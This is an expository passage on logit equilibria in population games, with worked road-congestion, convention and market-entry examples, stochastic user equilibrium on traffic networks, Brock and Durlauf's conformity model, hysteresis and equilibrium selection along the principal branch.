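Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, use the fact that g_N is a *Bernstein polynomial*. At p = 0 and p = 1, a player knows what the others will do, so g_N equals d_0 and d_(N−1) respectively. If d_k is linear in *k*, then g_N is linear in p. So when the payoff advantage is a linear function of the share of *other* players taking action 1, the finite game and the population game have the same symmetric logit equilibria, even with two players.

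The equilibrium differs slightly if players include themselves in the population they respond to. With ten drivers in the road game, a driver who takes road 1 adds a tenth to its load, and the equilibrium probability at λ = 2 is 0.552 instead of 0.566. With 100 drivers it is 0.565.

Curved payoffs make a larger difference. Suppose road 1 pays 1.2 minus the *square* of the share of other drivers on it, so that delays build up faster as the road fills, and the detour still pays 0.5. At λ = 2 the equilibria are:

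| Number of drivers | Probability of taking road 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.566 |
| 3 | 0.605 |
| 5 | 0.624 |
| 11 | 0.634 |
| 101 | 0.640 |
| Large population | 0.641 |

In a small group, the share of drivers on road 1 varies a lot from day to day. Delay rises more and more steeply with that share, so crowded days add more delay than quiet days save, and the average delay exceeds the delay at the average share. The excess is p(1 − p)/(N − 1), which is zero when everybody takes the same road and largest when the drivers are evenly split. If delay rose less and less steeply instead, small groups would use road 1 more than a large population does.

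If the advantage is a fixed continuous function of the share, g_N approaches that function at every point as N grows, and any limit of the finite equilibria is an equilibrium of the population game. This can fail if the function is discontinuous. In the subsidy example above, every finite group has a logit equilibrium because averaging over random crowds smooths out the jump, but as N grows these equilibria approach one half, which is not an equilibrium of the population game.

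Sometimes payoffs depend on the number of people instead of the share. In the *volunteer's dilemma*, everybody gets V if at least one player volunteers, and each volunteer pays a cost C. If each of the other players volunteers with probability p, the advantage of volunteering is V(1 − p)^(N−1) − C, which is linear in p for two players and more curved as N grows. With V = 0.8 and C = 0.2, the probability of volunteering in the symmetric Nash equilibrium falls so fast with group size that the chance of having no volunteer rises, from 6% for two players towards 25%. The advantage of volunteering is never below −0.2, so in the logit equilibrium the probability of volunteering never falls below 1/(1 + exp(0.2λ)), which is about 10% in the example Goeree and colleagues draw. The chance of having no volunteer therefore shrinks to zero in large groups.

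A finite game can also have equilibria in which identical players behave differently. In the *minority game*, an odd number of players each want to be on the less crowded of two sides, and there are Nash equilibria in which all players but one choose a side for certain. Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, find logit equilibria of the three-player version that approach equilibria of this kind as noise vanishes. A population state does not record which player does what, so the finite-game equilibria to compare with it are those in which all players use the same probabilities.

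Randomness in small numbers also matters in a large population if people learn about the population from a few observations. In Osawa's model, each person observes *k* others at random, calculates payoffs as if this sample were the whole population, and applies the logit rule. Curved payoffs then shift choices for the same reason as in a small group, and this shift, which he calls the *curvature premium*, shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Sampling error has a second effect because people choose before the averaging over samples. With two actions, it pushes people towards whichever action pays less, even when payoffs are linear, as Osawa's earlier *Equilibrium Distortion with Dual Noise* (2025) shows.

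### The feedback multiplier

With fixed payoffs and two actions, a small increase in λ raises the share of action 1 at the rate x(1 − x)g. In a population game the shift changes g as well, and this causes a further shift. Differentiating both sides of ln(x/(1 − x)) = λg(x) with respect to λ accounts for all of it:

(dx/dλ) / [x(1 − x)] = g(x) + λg′(x) dx/dλ,

where g′(x) is the slope of g. Collecting the terms in dx/dλ gives

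dx/dλ = x(1 − x)g(x) / [1 − λx(1 − x)g′(x)].

The numerator is the direct effect. The *feedback multiplier* is the factor

1 / [1 − λx(1 − x)g′(x)],

by which the population's reaction enlarges or shrinks it. Let r stand for λx(1 − x)g′(x). If 1% of the population moves to action 1, the advantage changes by 0.01 · g′(x), and this change makes a further r% move. They cause another r²% to move, and so on. When r is between −1 and 1, the total is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r). The formula for the multiplier also holds outside that range, where the series does not converge.

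The same multiplier applies to every small change that acts through payoffs. If the government pays drivers a small bonus *b* to use road 1, the share of drivers on that road rises by λx(1 − x)b times the multiplier.

How the population responds depends mainly on the sign of the slope. Under negative feedback, r is negative and the multiplier lies between 0 and 1, so the population moves in the direction of the direct effect but less far. In the road game at λ = 2, the multiplier is 0.67, and the share on road 1 rises by 0.022 per unit of λ instead of 0.033. If g is flat, the multiplier is 1.

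Under positive feedback with r below 1, the multiplier is greater than 1. In the convention game at λ = 1 and an even split, it is 2. A bonus of 0.04 for standard 1 would directly attract one extra person in a hundred, and feedback raises the total to two. As r approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit. The formula breaks down at r = 1, where logit equilibria can appear or disappear as λ changes.

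When r is greater than 1, the multiplier is negative and the equilibrium moves against the direct effect. At λ = 3, the even split in the convention game has a multiplier of −2, so the bonus of 0.04 lowers the equilibrium share of standard 1 from 50% to about 44%. Goeree and colleagues find the same reversal in a game where two people choose between high and low effort. At the middle of the game's three equilibria, cutting the cost of high effort makes people less likely to choose it. They take this as a sign that the middle equilibrium is unstable, so one should not expect a population to follow it.

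### What happens as λ grows

In the road game, the equilibrium share on road 1 is 0.566 at λ = 2, 0.642 at λ = 10 and 0.692 at λ = 100, approaching the Nash share of 0.7. More generally, if a sequence of logit equilibria with λ going to infinity approaches a state x\*, then x\* is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose action *i* has a lower payoff than action *j* at x\*. Because payoffs are continuous, the payoff of *i* is also lower by at least some fixed δ > 0 in all later equilibria of the sequence. The logit rule then makes the share of *i* at most exp(−λδ) times the share of *j*, which goes to zero. So only actions with the highest payoff are used at x\*.

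Any infinite sequence of population states has a convergent subsequence, so every game has at least one such limit. Cianfanelli and Como also prove that every *strict* Nash equilibrium, where everybody takes the same action and any other action would give a lower payoff, is a limit.

Some Nash equilibria are not limits of logit equilibria as λ grows. Suppose joining a network gives a payoff equal to the share *x* of people who have joined, while staying out gives zero. If nobody has joined, joining also gives zero, so *x* = 0 is a Nash equilibrium. But joining is never worse than staying out, so at least half the population joins in any logit equilibrium, whatever the value of λ. The share is 84% at λ = 2 and tends to 1 as λ grows.

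Gavin and colleagues state that in two-action games with linear payoffs the logit equilibria converge to the full set of Nash equilibria. The network game has linear payoffs and seems to contradict this result, but they count x = 0 as an equilibrium only if action 2 has a strictly higher payoff there. Under the usual definition, which allows ties, their result does not hold for every game.

Ties can also lead the limit to put weight on a weakly dominated action. Suppose action 1 always has payoff 1, action 3 always has payoff 0, and action 2 has payoff 1 minus the share taking action 3. Action 2 is never better than action 1 and is worse whenever anybody takes action 3. At λ = 5, action 1 has a share of 50.3% and action 2 has 49.4%, and both tend to one half as λ grows. This happens because the share taking action 3 falls so quickly that λ times the payoff gap between actions 1 and 2 goes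 to zero. *Empirical Equilibrium* (2018) examines limits of a wider class of noisy behaviour, in which better actions are never chosen less often than worse ones. It gives one game where these limits exclude some Nash equilibria and another where they put weight on a weakly dominated action.

### Dominated actions and refinements

A *refinement* of Nash equilibrium is a rule that keeps some Nash equilibria and discards the rest as unreasonable. Reinhard Selten and Roger Myerson defined refinements in which players sometimes make mistakes, or tremble, so that every action is possible. They kept the equilibria that survive as the trembles shrink to zero. In a logit equilibrium with finite λ, the noise remains, and the result is usually not a Nash equilibrium. Players use every action, so it can be a Nash equilibrium only if all actions have equal payoffs, in which case the logit rule gives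 them equal shares. The even split in the convention game is an example.

An action is *strictly dominated* if another action gives a higher payoff whatever other people do. Nobody plays such an action in a Nash equilibrium, but a positive share of people play it in every logit equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma that Goeree and colleagues analyse, two people who both cooperate get 7 each, and two who both defect get 4 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 12 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore always gives a lower payoff, by 4 if the other person defects and by 5 if the other person cooperates. In the logit equilibrium, about 16% of people still cooperate at λ = 0.4, and about one in ten million do at λ = 4.

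People who choose a dominated action also affect everyone else. If the road game gains a third road that always pays 0, and so is always five minutes slower than the detour, the Nash equilibrium does not change because nobody uses the new road. At λ = 2, however, 13% of drivers take it, which reduces the share on road 1 from 56.6% to 51.4% and makes trips on road 1 about half a minute faster.

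## When popularity lowers an action's payoff

Crowding weakens the effect of almost any change in a population. When the slow third road opened in the example above, road 1 kept 51.4% of drivers instead of the 48.9% it would have had at the old travel times. Similarly, each firm that enters a market lowers the profits of the other entrants, which keeps further firms out.

### One equilibrium at every λ

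When popularity lowers an action's payoff advantage, a two-action game has exactly one logit equilibrium at every λ. The equilibrium condition says that the function

h(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − λg(x)

equals zero. The log-odds rise strictly from minus infinity at x = 0 to plus infinity at x = 1. If g never rises, −λg never falls. So h climbs strictly and continuously from minus infinity to plus infinity, and it equals zero at exactly one x.

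The proof also works if g is nonlinear or flat in places. If g is zero for every x between 0.6 and 0.8, every state in that range is a Nash equilibrium, but there is still only one logit equilibrium at each λ. As λ grows, this equilibrium approaches 0.6, the end of the range nearest an even split.

A game without negative feedback can also have a unique logit equilibrium at every λ. Gavin and colleagues prove this for linear payoffs when one action is at least as good as the other in every state, even if its advantage grows with its popularity.

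### Solving the road game

In the road game g(x) = 0.7 − x, so the equilibrium solves

ln(x/(1 − x)) = λ(0.7 − x).

At λ = 0 the right-hand side is zero and x = 0.5. For any other λ, the equilibrium lies above any x where h is negative and below any x where h is positive, because h always increases with x.

Take λ = 10. At x = 0.5, h is 0 − 2 = −2, and at x = 0.7 it is 0.847 − 0 = 0.847, so the equilibrium lies between them. At 0.6, h is 0.405 − 1 = −0.595. At 0.65 it is 0.619 − 0.5 = 0.119, and at 0.64 it is 0.575 − 0.6 = −0.025. The equilibrium is therefore between 0.64 and 0.65, and a few more trials give 0.642. The same method gives the other rows of this table:

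| λ | Share on road 1 | Time saved by taking road 1 | Feedback multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.0 minutes | 1 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 1.6 minutes | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.566 | 1.3 minutes | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.642 | 35 seconds | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.692 | 5 seconds | 0.04 |
| Limit (Nash) | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |

The last column gives the multiplier 1/[1 − λx(1 − x)g′(x)], derived in the previous section, with g′(x) = −1. At λ = 10, λx(1 − x) = 10 × 0.642 × 0.358 = 2.30, so the multiplier is 1/3.30 = 0.30.

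### Between an even split and the Nash equilibrium

Every share in the table lies between 0.5 and 0.7. If 70% of drivers took road 1, the two roads would be equally fast, and only half of the drivers would choose road 1 under the logit rule. More than half choose it only if it is faster, and it is faster only if fewer than 70% take it.

The same reasoning applies to any game in which g falls and has a Nash equilibrium x\* where both actions are used. If x\* is above one half, h is negative at 0.5 and positive at x\*, so the logit equilibrium lies between the two and moves steadily towards x\* as λ rises. A noisy population therefore uses the majority action less than it would in the Nash equilibrium, so that action keeps a higher payoff than the other. If x\* is below one half, the logit equilibrium lies above x\*.

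This pattern does not depend on the exponential formula. Goeree and colleagues use Luce's ratio rule to solve the congestion game with payoffs V − p and 0.5, and get p = 0.5 at V = 1 and p = 2/3 at V = 5/3. For the road game, where V = 1.2, their equation gives p = 0.561, again below the 0.7 at which the two payoffs are equal.

In a market-entry game, suppose staying out pays 0 and entering pays c − x, where x is the share of people who enter and c is the share at which entrants break even. In the Nash equilibrium, x = c. At λ = 10, a market with c = 0.8 attracts 71% of people, and the entrants earn 0.09 each. A market with c = 0.2 attracts 29%, and the entrants lose 0.09 each. So the model predicts too much entry into small markets without assuming that entrants are overconfident. A later section describes group experiments that test this prediction.

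Noise can raise the average payoff. With fixed payoffs the average always rises with λ, but in the road game it is

x(1.2 − x) + 0.5(1 − x) = 0.5 + x(0.7 − x),

which falls from 0.600 at λ = 0 to 0.537 at λ = 10 and 0.500 in the Nash equilibrium. Counting travel time alone, the average driver loses a minute as λ goes from zero to infinity. This happens because each driver who joins road 1 slows everyone already on it, and a population that chooses more precisely sends more drivers there. In the small market the effect goes the other way. The average payoff there rises from −0.15 to 0 as λ grows, because fewer people enter at a loss.

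### Why the response to a payoff change is damped

Suppose the payoff advantage is g(x) = a − bx. The number a is the advantage of action 1 when nobody takes it, and b measures how fast crowding erodes the advantage. A planner who widens road 1 or lowers its toll raises a. As with the bonus in the previous section, the response is the direct effect times the multiplier:

dx/da = λx(1 − x) / [1 + λbx(1 − x)].

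The numerator is the response at fixed payoffs. It can be as large as λ/4, so without feedback the population's response to a small change can grow without limit as λ grows. With feedback, the response is always below 1/b.

It is easier to see why if we turn the formula upside down:

1/(dx/da) = 1/[λx(1 − x)] + b.

Two terms limit the population's response. The first comes from noise and shrinks as λ grows. The second comes from crowding and does not depend on λ. In the road game, where b = 1, the two terms are equal when λ is just over 4. Noise is the main limit below that value, and crowding is the main limit above it.

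| λ | Response at fixed payoffs | Response with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 21.3 | 0.96 |
| Limit | no limit | 1 |

Between λ = 10 and λ = 100 the response at fixed payoffs grows ninefold, while the response with feedback grows by about a third. The limit of 1/b is also the response of the Nash equilibrium, which is x\* = a/b as long as both actions are in use. (If a exceeds b, everyone takes action 1 in the limit and a further rise in a changes nothing.)

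These rates are for small changes, but a larger change shows the same effect. Suppose λ = 10 and roadworks make road 1 a minute faster, so that a rises from 0.7 to 0.8. The share of drivers on road 1 rises from 64% to 71%, because the road slows as drivers join it. If travel times did not respond to the extra drivers, the share would rise to 83%.

When λ is high, a planner needs an accurate estimate of b but only a rough estimate of λ. When λ is low, the opposite is true.

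Steep crowding also brings the population closer to the Nash equilibrium. For large λ the distance between the two is about

x\* − x ≈ ln(x\*/(1 − x\*)) / (λb),

so doubling b does as much as doubling λ.

### Stochastic user equilibrium

Transport engineers study the same model on whole road networks. Planners use it to predict, for example, how an extra freeway lane or a lower bridge toll would change traffic (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, *Transportation Network Analysis*, 2025). In the network's Nash equilibrium, which engineers call *user equilibrium* or *Wardrop equilibrium* after John Wardrop, no driver can save time by switching routes. *On Stochastic Models of Traffic Assignment* (Daganzo and Sheffi, 1977) extended the idea to drivers who misperceive travel times. In a *stochastic user equilibrium*, no driver *believes* that switching would save time. If the errors follow the Gumbel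 distribution, this is a logit equilibrium.

For example, suppose 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city centre each morning. Route A takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 drivers on it. Route B takes 15 minutes plus half a minute for every 100 drivers on it. If x is the share of drivers on route A, route A takes 10 + 10x minutes and route B takes 15 + 5(1 − x) minutes, so route A saves 10 − 15x minutes. In the user equilibrium, about 667 drivers take route A and both routes take about 16.7 minutes.

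Now let λ be 0.2 per minute, the same as 2 per ten minutes. The stochastic user equilibrium solves

ln(x/(1 − x)) = 0.2(10 − 15x).

The solution is x = 0.571. So 571 drivers take route A, which needs 15.7 minutes, and 429 take route B, which needs 17.1.

On a real network, routes share roads, and drivers with different destinations slow each other down. The equilibrium is still unique under fairly mild conditions. Fisk (1980), in *Some developments in equilibrium traffic assignment*, formulated an optimisation problem whose solution is the logit route split with congestion included. The function to minimise combines congestion costs with an entropy term, which the section on games with more than two actions explains. This function is strictly convex, so it has only one minimum.

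Bagchi and Boyles (2026), in *Spectral analysis of the logit mapping and implications for stochastic user equilibrium*, show that feedback on a network damps changes much as it does with two roads. They assume that each road's travel time depends only on that road's traffic and never falls as traffic grows. With two actions, the number r = λx(1 − x)g′(x) describes how the population reacts to a shift of drivers. On a network, a matrix replaces r, and each of its eigenvalues acts as r for one pattern of rerouting. They prove that all these eigenvalues are real and none is positive, so the multiplier 1/(1 − r) is at most 1 for every pattern.

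This result also helps compute the equilibrium. At λ = 10, drivers in the road game who all reconsider at once swing back and forth between the roads forever. An analyst can avoid this by moving only part of the way towards the logit response at each step. With half steps, the share on road 1 goes from 50% to 69.0%, 60.7%, 66.2% and 62.8%, and converges to 64.2%. Near the equilibrium, any step below about 0.6 converges. Bagchi and Boyles use the eigenvalues to find how large a step is safe on a network, and solve models of the Chicago and Philadelphia regions with tens of thousands of road links.

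### How close real networks come to user equilibrium

In *DiLLSUE*, Li, Chen and Jin (2026) measured the gap between logit and user equilibrium on standard test networks. In their version of logit equilibrium, drivers apply the logit rule at each junction instead of choosing a whole route in advance. They computed the two equilibria with unrelated methods for 200 variations of demand, road capacity and travel times, and compared the traffic on each road.

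The same λ would have meant nearly random choice on one test network and nearly perfect choice on another, because average trip costs on empty roads differed by a factor of about thirty between networks. The study therefore fixed τ, which is λ multiplied by that average cost. On the Sioux Falls network, with 24 junctions and 76 links, traffic on individual roads differed from user equilibrium by 28.6% on average at τ = 1 and by 0.33% at τ = 100. On the Eastern Massachusetts network, the average difference was still 11.2% at τ = 100.

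Sioux Falls is the most congested of the test networks and Eastern Massachusetts is lightly loaded, so the difference fits the formula above, in which steeper crowding shrinks the gap. The networks differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence. The gaps on the Barcelona and Winnipeg networks were 65% and 74% at τ = 100, but they are poor evidence about the logit rule. Li and colleagues used a shortcut there that leaves out some roads, and they capped the effect of congestion, so extra traffic no longer slowed the fullest roads.

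### Routes that overlap

The logit rule treats routes that share most of their length as separate options, just as it does the red and blue buses in the earlier example. Suppose that route B forks just before the city centre, and drivers can go round either side of the same block in the same time. The logit rule counts three routes, so the number of drivers on route A falls from 571 to 472, although the fork saves nobody any time. The fork has the same effect as a 3.5-minute improvement to route B, as the duplicate road did earlier at the same λ.

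Negative feedback limits this error. At the old travel times, only 400 drivers would have stayed on route A, but more stay because route A speeds up as drivers leave it and route B slows down as they join. A higher λ also reduces the error. At λ = 2 per minute, the fork affects drivers' choices only as much as a 21-second cut in route B's travel time would.

A city's road network contains a huge number of overlapping routes, so the predicted traffic depends on which routes the analyst includes. One common method counts only routes on which a driver always moves away from the starting point. Li and colleagues tested a similar rule, which keeps a road only if it brings drivers closer to their destination, as measured by travel times on an empty network. On the Sioux Falls network, the rule changed the predicted traffic on individual roads by about 24% on average, almost regardless of τ. The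 rule drops roads that become worth using only when others fill up. Using congested travel times instead removed most of the error on the Eastern Massachusetts network.

Daganzo and Sheffi raised the problem of overlap in 1977, and their probit model avoids it. In that model, a driver who misjudges a shared stretch of road misjudges every route that uses it. Analysts usually have to simulate the route shares, which Bagchi and Boyles say has limited the model's use. Bagchi and Boyles also describe two modified logit rules, *C-logit* and *path-size logit*, which keep the logit formula but lower a route's payoff according to how much it overlaps with others. In the example, a penalty of 3.5 minutes on each side of the fork brings route A back to 571 drivers.

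### Drivers with different costs

So far, all drivers on the same trip have valued travel time in the same way. Cianfanelli and Como study groups that differ, such as commuters who hate queues and holidaymakers who hardly mind them. When all drivers have the same costs, there is only one logit equilibrium at every noise level on any network. With several groups, whether there is only one depends on the shape of the network.

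Parallel roads between two places still have only one equilibrium. If there were two, an old one and a new one, some roads would carry more traffic in the new one. Those roads would be at least as slow for every group as before, and all the other roads would be at least as fast. Under the logit rule, no group would then send a larger share of its drivers to the busier roads, so the combined traffic on those roads could not have risen. But each of them carries more traffic, which is a contradiction.

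Cianfanelli and Como prove that the equilibrium is also unique for parallel roads joined in series, such as a choice of bridge followed by a choice of street on the far side, if every road is open to every group. A driver's costs on the two stages add up, and the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so under the logit rule the choice of bridge does not affect the choice of street. Each stage then behaves like a separate set of parallel roads. Cianfanelli and Como also prove that a population following the logit dynamic converges to the equilibrium from any starting point.

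In one of their examples, two groups of drivers of equal size pass through two such stages with two roads each. In every Nash equilibrium, all of the first group and a quarter of the second take road 1 at each stage, but the share of the second group that takes road 1 both times can be anything from zero to a quarter. As noise vanishes, the logit equilibria approach a single one of these states, in which the second group's choices at the two stages are independent, so the share is a quarter of a quarter, or one sixteenth.

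Uniqueness can fail on other networks. Cianfanelli and Como give an example with two main roads, each of which later forks into two streets, and three groups of drivers, some of whom cannot use every street. In one Nash equilibrium, the largest group takes the first main road and the two smaller groups take the second. In another, these choices are reversed. In simulations at λ = 20, traffic settled near one or the other depending on how drivers were initially distributed. At low λ, only one equilibrium remained. Each road still gets slower as it fills, but drivers who move onto a road can displace another group, freeing space that can make the move more attractive to the rest of their own group.

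## When popularity raises an action's payoff

Each person who adopts a messaging app makes it more useful to everyone who already has it, so adoption encourages further adoption. In the convention game with an even split, the feedback multiplier rises from 2 at λ = 1 to 20 at λ = 1.9. Above λ = 2, the population can settle on either standard, depending on its history.

### How strong the feedback must be

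Suppose the payoff advantage of action 1 is g(x) = a + bx, with b greater than zero. The logit equilibria are the shares at which the function

D(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − λ(a + bx)

equals zero. (The previous section called this function h(x), but h has another meaning below.) Its slope is 1/[x(1 − x)] − λb. Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, the first term is never less than 4. If λb ≤ 4, then D always rises, and there is one equilibrium.

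If λb is greater than 4, D rises, falls and then rises again. It falls between the two shares

x = ½[1 ± √(1 − 4/(λb))].

There are three equilibria if D is above zero at the lower of these shares and below zero at the upper one. If D has the same sign at both, there is only one. The earlier network example, where g(x) = x, has only one equilibrium even at λ = 10, because the payoff from joining is never lower than the payoff from staying out.

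The number 4 comes from the logit rule, under which r in the feedback multiplier is at most λb/4. When λb is below 4, each person who moves therefore attracts less than one other person. The same argument applies to nonlinear payoffs, so a game has only one logit equilibrium if the slope of g never exceeds 4/λ.

### Solving the convention game

In the convention game g(x) = 2x − 1, so b = 2 and the critical value of λ is 2. Let m = 2x − 1, which is the share using standard 1 minus the share using standard 2. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero at an even split. The equilibrium condition becomes ln((1 + m)/(1 − m)) = λm. The left side is twice the inverse hyperbolic tangent of m, written artanh(m), so

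m = tanh(λm/2).

The even split, m = 0, is always a solution. Above λ = 2 there are two more, one with a majority on each standard. At λ = 3 we can find the solution with a majority on standard 1 by starting with everyone on that standard and applying the logit rule repeatedly. The share on standard 1 falls from 100% to 95.3%, 93.8%, 93.3% and 93.1%, and settles at 92.9%.

| λ | Share using the majority standard | Average payoff |
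|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 2.01 | 0.561 | 0.51 |
| 2.1 | 0.685 | 0.57 |
| 2.5 | 0.855 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.929 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.979 | 0.96 |

The majority grows fast just above the critical value. For small m, artanh(m) is about m + m³/3, which gives m ≈ √(3(λ/2 − 1)). The square root makes the curve vertical at λ = 2, so raising λ from 2 to 2.01 produces a 56% majority. The average payoff, which fell with λ in the road game, rises here because a more precise choice of standard helps the other users of that standard.

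Computing λ from the majority share x is easier than computing x from λ, because λ = ln(x/(1 − x))/(2x − 1). For example, a 90% majority requires λ of about 2.75.

Above the critical value, the even split is still an equilibrium, but an unstable one. Suppose λ = 3 and the share using standard 1 happens to be 51%. The logit rule then sends 51.5% of people to standard 1, and if the share rises to 51.5%, it sends 52.2%. Any small imbalance grows until one standard has 92.9% of users. Near 92.9%, a one-percentage-point deviation changes the logit response by only 0.39 points, so people who revise their choices bring the share back. On a graph, the logit response curve crosses the 45-degree line at each equilibrium, and a deviation grows if the curve's slope there is above 1 and shrinks if it is between 0 and 1. The slope is 1.5 at the even split and 0.39 at the other two equilibria.

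### Brock and Durlauf's model of conformity

Economists use the same equation to study decisions that people make partly to fit in, such as whether to finish school. In their model of these decisions, Brock and Durlauf (2001), in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I*, code the two choices as +1 and −1, so that the average choice in the population is m. A person who makes choice ω, which is either +1 or −1, has the payoff

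hω + Jωm,

plus a random disturbance. The number h is a private bias towards +1, and J measures the desire to conform. Choosing +1 instead of −1 raises the payoff by 2h + 2Jm. If people follow the logit rule with rationality parameter β, the equilibrium condition is

m = tanh(βh + βJm).

Physicists use this equation to model magnets, where m is the magnetisation, h is an outside magnetic field and J is the strength of the atoms' tendency to align with each other.

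The model is a two-action population game with a linear g. It corresponds to the symbols used so far as follows:

| Brock and Durlauf | Two-action population game |
|---|---|
| β | λ |
| J | b/4 |
| h | g(1/2)/2 |
| βJ | λb/4 |

When h is zero, there are three equilibria if βJ > 1, which is equivalent to λb > 4. A later section covers how economists estimate β, J and h from data.

A private bias can remove two of the three equilibria, because a strong enough reason to choose +1 overcomes the pull of a majority choosing −1. Let K = βJ and rearrange the equilibrium condition as

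βh = artanh(m) − Km.

Each value of m requires exactly one bias. The right side has slope 1/(1 − m²) − K. If K > 1, it therefore rises, falls and rises again as m goes from −1 to 1, and it turns at m = ±√(1 − 1/K). Its height at the negative turning point is

H = Km − artanh(m), evaluated at m = √(1 − 1/K),

and its height at the positive turning point is −H. A bias βh strictly between −H and H crosses the curve three times, and a larger bias in either direction crosses it once. For K = 2, m is 0.707 and H = 1.414 − 0.881 = 0.533.

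For the convention game, suppose that every user of standard 1 gets a bonus c, so that g(x) = 2x − 1 + c. Then h = c/2 and K = λ/2, and there are three equilibria only if c is less than 2H/λ:

| λ | Bonus above which only one equilibrium remains |
|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 |
| Limit | 1 |

The limit of 1 is the payoff advantage of a standard that everybody uses. A population that responds precisely to payoffs stays with the old standard until the bonus exceeds this advantage. A noisier population switches at a smaller bonus, because some people always use the new standard, which raises its payoff.

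The model can explain why similar groups behave very differently. At λ = 3 and h = 0, 93% of pupils in one school could make a choice that only 7% make in another, although private incentives are the same in both. Brock and Durlauf also use the model to explain threshold effects in individual behaviour and income differences between ethnic groups.

### Which two-action games can have several equilibria

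With linear payoffs, the values of g at the two ends, g(0) and g(1), determine the kind of game. Gavin and colleagues use this to classify all two-action games with linear payoffs:

| Advantage of action 1 when nobody uses it, g(0) | Advantage when everybody uses it, g(1) | Kind of game | Nash equilibria | Logit equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or positive | Zero or positive | Action 1 dominates | x = 1 | One at every λ |
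| Zero or negative | Zero or negative | Action 2 dominates, as defection does in the prisoner's dilemma | x = 0 | One at every λ |
| Positive | Negative | Anti-coordination, as in the road game | One, with both actions in use | One at every λ |
| Negative | Positive | Coordination, as in the convention game | x = 0, x = 1 and one in between | One at low λ, three at high λ |

The first two rows leave out the case where g is zero everywhere and count only strict equilibria at the ends.

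A coordination game has one logit equilibrium when λ is below a critical value and three when λ is above it. If g(0) = −g(1), as in the convention game, the critical value is 2/g(1), and there is one equilibrium at that value. Otherwise, the critical value is higher than 4/b and has no simple formula, and there are two equilibria at that value. Gavin and colleagues define it through an equation that uses the Lambert W function. The condition |λg(1/2)/2| = H, with K = λb/4, gives the same value and is easier to solve by trial and error.

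Gavin and colleagues call the change from one equilibrium to three a *pitchfork bifurcation*, in which the original equilibrium splits. This happens in the convention game only because its two standards are equally good. If one standard is even slightly better, the original equilibrium continues without splitting, and two new ones appear some distance away in a *fold* or *saddle-node bifurcation*.

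### Jumps and hysteresis

Suppose λ = 3 and 7.1% of people use standard 1, while the rest use standard 2. A government introduces a bonus for standard 1 and raises it slowly. The share of standard 1 is 9.1% at a bonus of 0.05, 12.4% at 0.10, and 21% just above 0.138. At that point the equilibrium in which most people use standard 2 merges with the unstable one and disappears. In the only remaining equilibrium, 96% of people use standard 1, so a tiny further increase in the bonus moves three quarters of the population to standard 1.

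If the government then withdraws the bonus, the share of standard 1 falls only to 92.9%. To bring standard 2 back, it would have to give that standard's users a bonus of 0.138. For any bonus between −0.138 and 0.138, the population's state depends on which way the bonus has been moving, a dependence on the past called *hysteresis*.

A slow change in λ has a similar effect if one standard is better than the other. Suppose standard 1 has a permanent advantage of 0.1 from better software, but λ = 4 and most people use standard 2 because it came first. If λ falls slowly to 2.7 and then rises again, the equilibrium share of standard 1 changes as follows:

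| λ | Share of standard 1 as λ falls | Share of standard 1 as λ rises again |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 95.4% |
| 2.8 | 18.4% | 93.9% |
| 2.7 | 93.1% | 93.1% |

The critical value of λ is 2.74. Below it, choices are too noisy to sustain a majority on the inferior standard. When λ rises again, the better standard already has a large majority, and greater precision only enlarges it.

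Romero (2011) produced hysteresis in the laboratory with a minimum-effort game, in which each member's payoff rises with the lowest effort in the group and falls with the cost of their own effort. When the cost of effort was 0.5, groups chose high effort 85% of the time if the cost had risen to that level and 13% of the time if it had fallen to it. Payoffs were the same in both cases, so an equilibrium model that ignores history cannot explain the difference. However, the groups were small and the experiment varied cost rather than λ, so it is not evidence that a large population would react to a change in λ as the table shows.

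The sudden jumps also belong to *catastrophe theory*, which the mathematician René Thom developed around 1970 to classify the ways in which smooth changes in conditions can produce abrupt changes in outcomes. Harré, Harris and McCallum (2019), in *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics*, review its use in economics. Their simplest example is the equation

−m³ + u_1m + u_2 = 0,

where u_1 and u_2 are conditions that can vary. Brock and Durlauf's model reduces to this equation when m is small, with u_1 = 3(K − 1) and u_2 = 3βh. On a graph with u_1 and u_2 as axes, the region with three solutions is a wedge that narrows to a point at zero, called a *cusp*. Applied mathematicians used catastrophe theory loosely in many fields in the 1970s, and the backlash left it with few followers in economics. In logit games the equations follow from the payoffs and the choice rule, so the jumps are results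 of the model and not just an analogy.

### The principal branch

A model with three equilibria does not determine which one to expect. McKelvey and Palfrey suggested following the equilibria from λ = 0, where everyone chooses at random and there is only one equilibrium. The continuous path from there is the *principal branch*, and the Nash equilibrium it approaches as λ grows is the *logit selection*. Zhang (2016) proves in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games* that almost every game has exactly one such path and that it leads to a single Nash equilibrium. The result also holds for many other noisy choice rules.

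With two actions and linear payoffs, g(1/2) determines where the path goes. Suppose action 1 is better at an even split, so that g(1/2) > 0. Then D(1/2) = −λg(1/2) is negative for every λ > 0, so the even split is not an equilibrium for any such λ. As λ increases from zero, the share taking action 1 initially rises from one half at the rate g(1/2)/4. Because the path is continuous and cannot cross one half, it stays above one half for all λ > 0.

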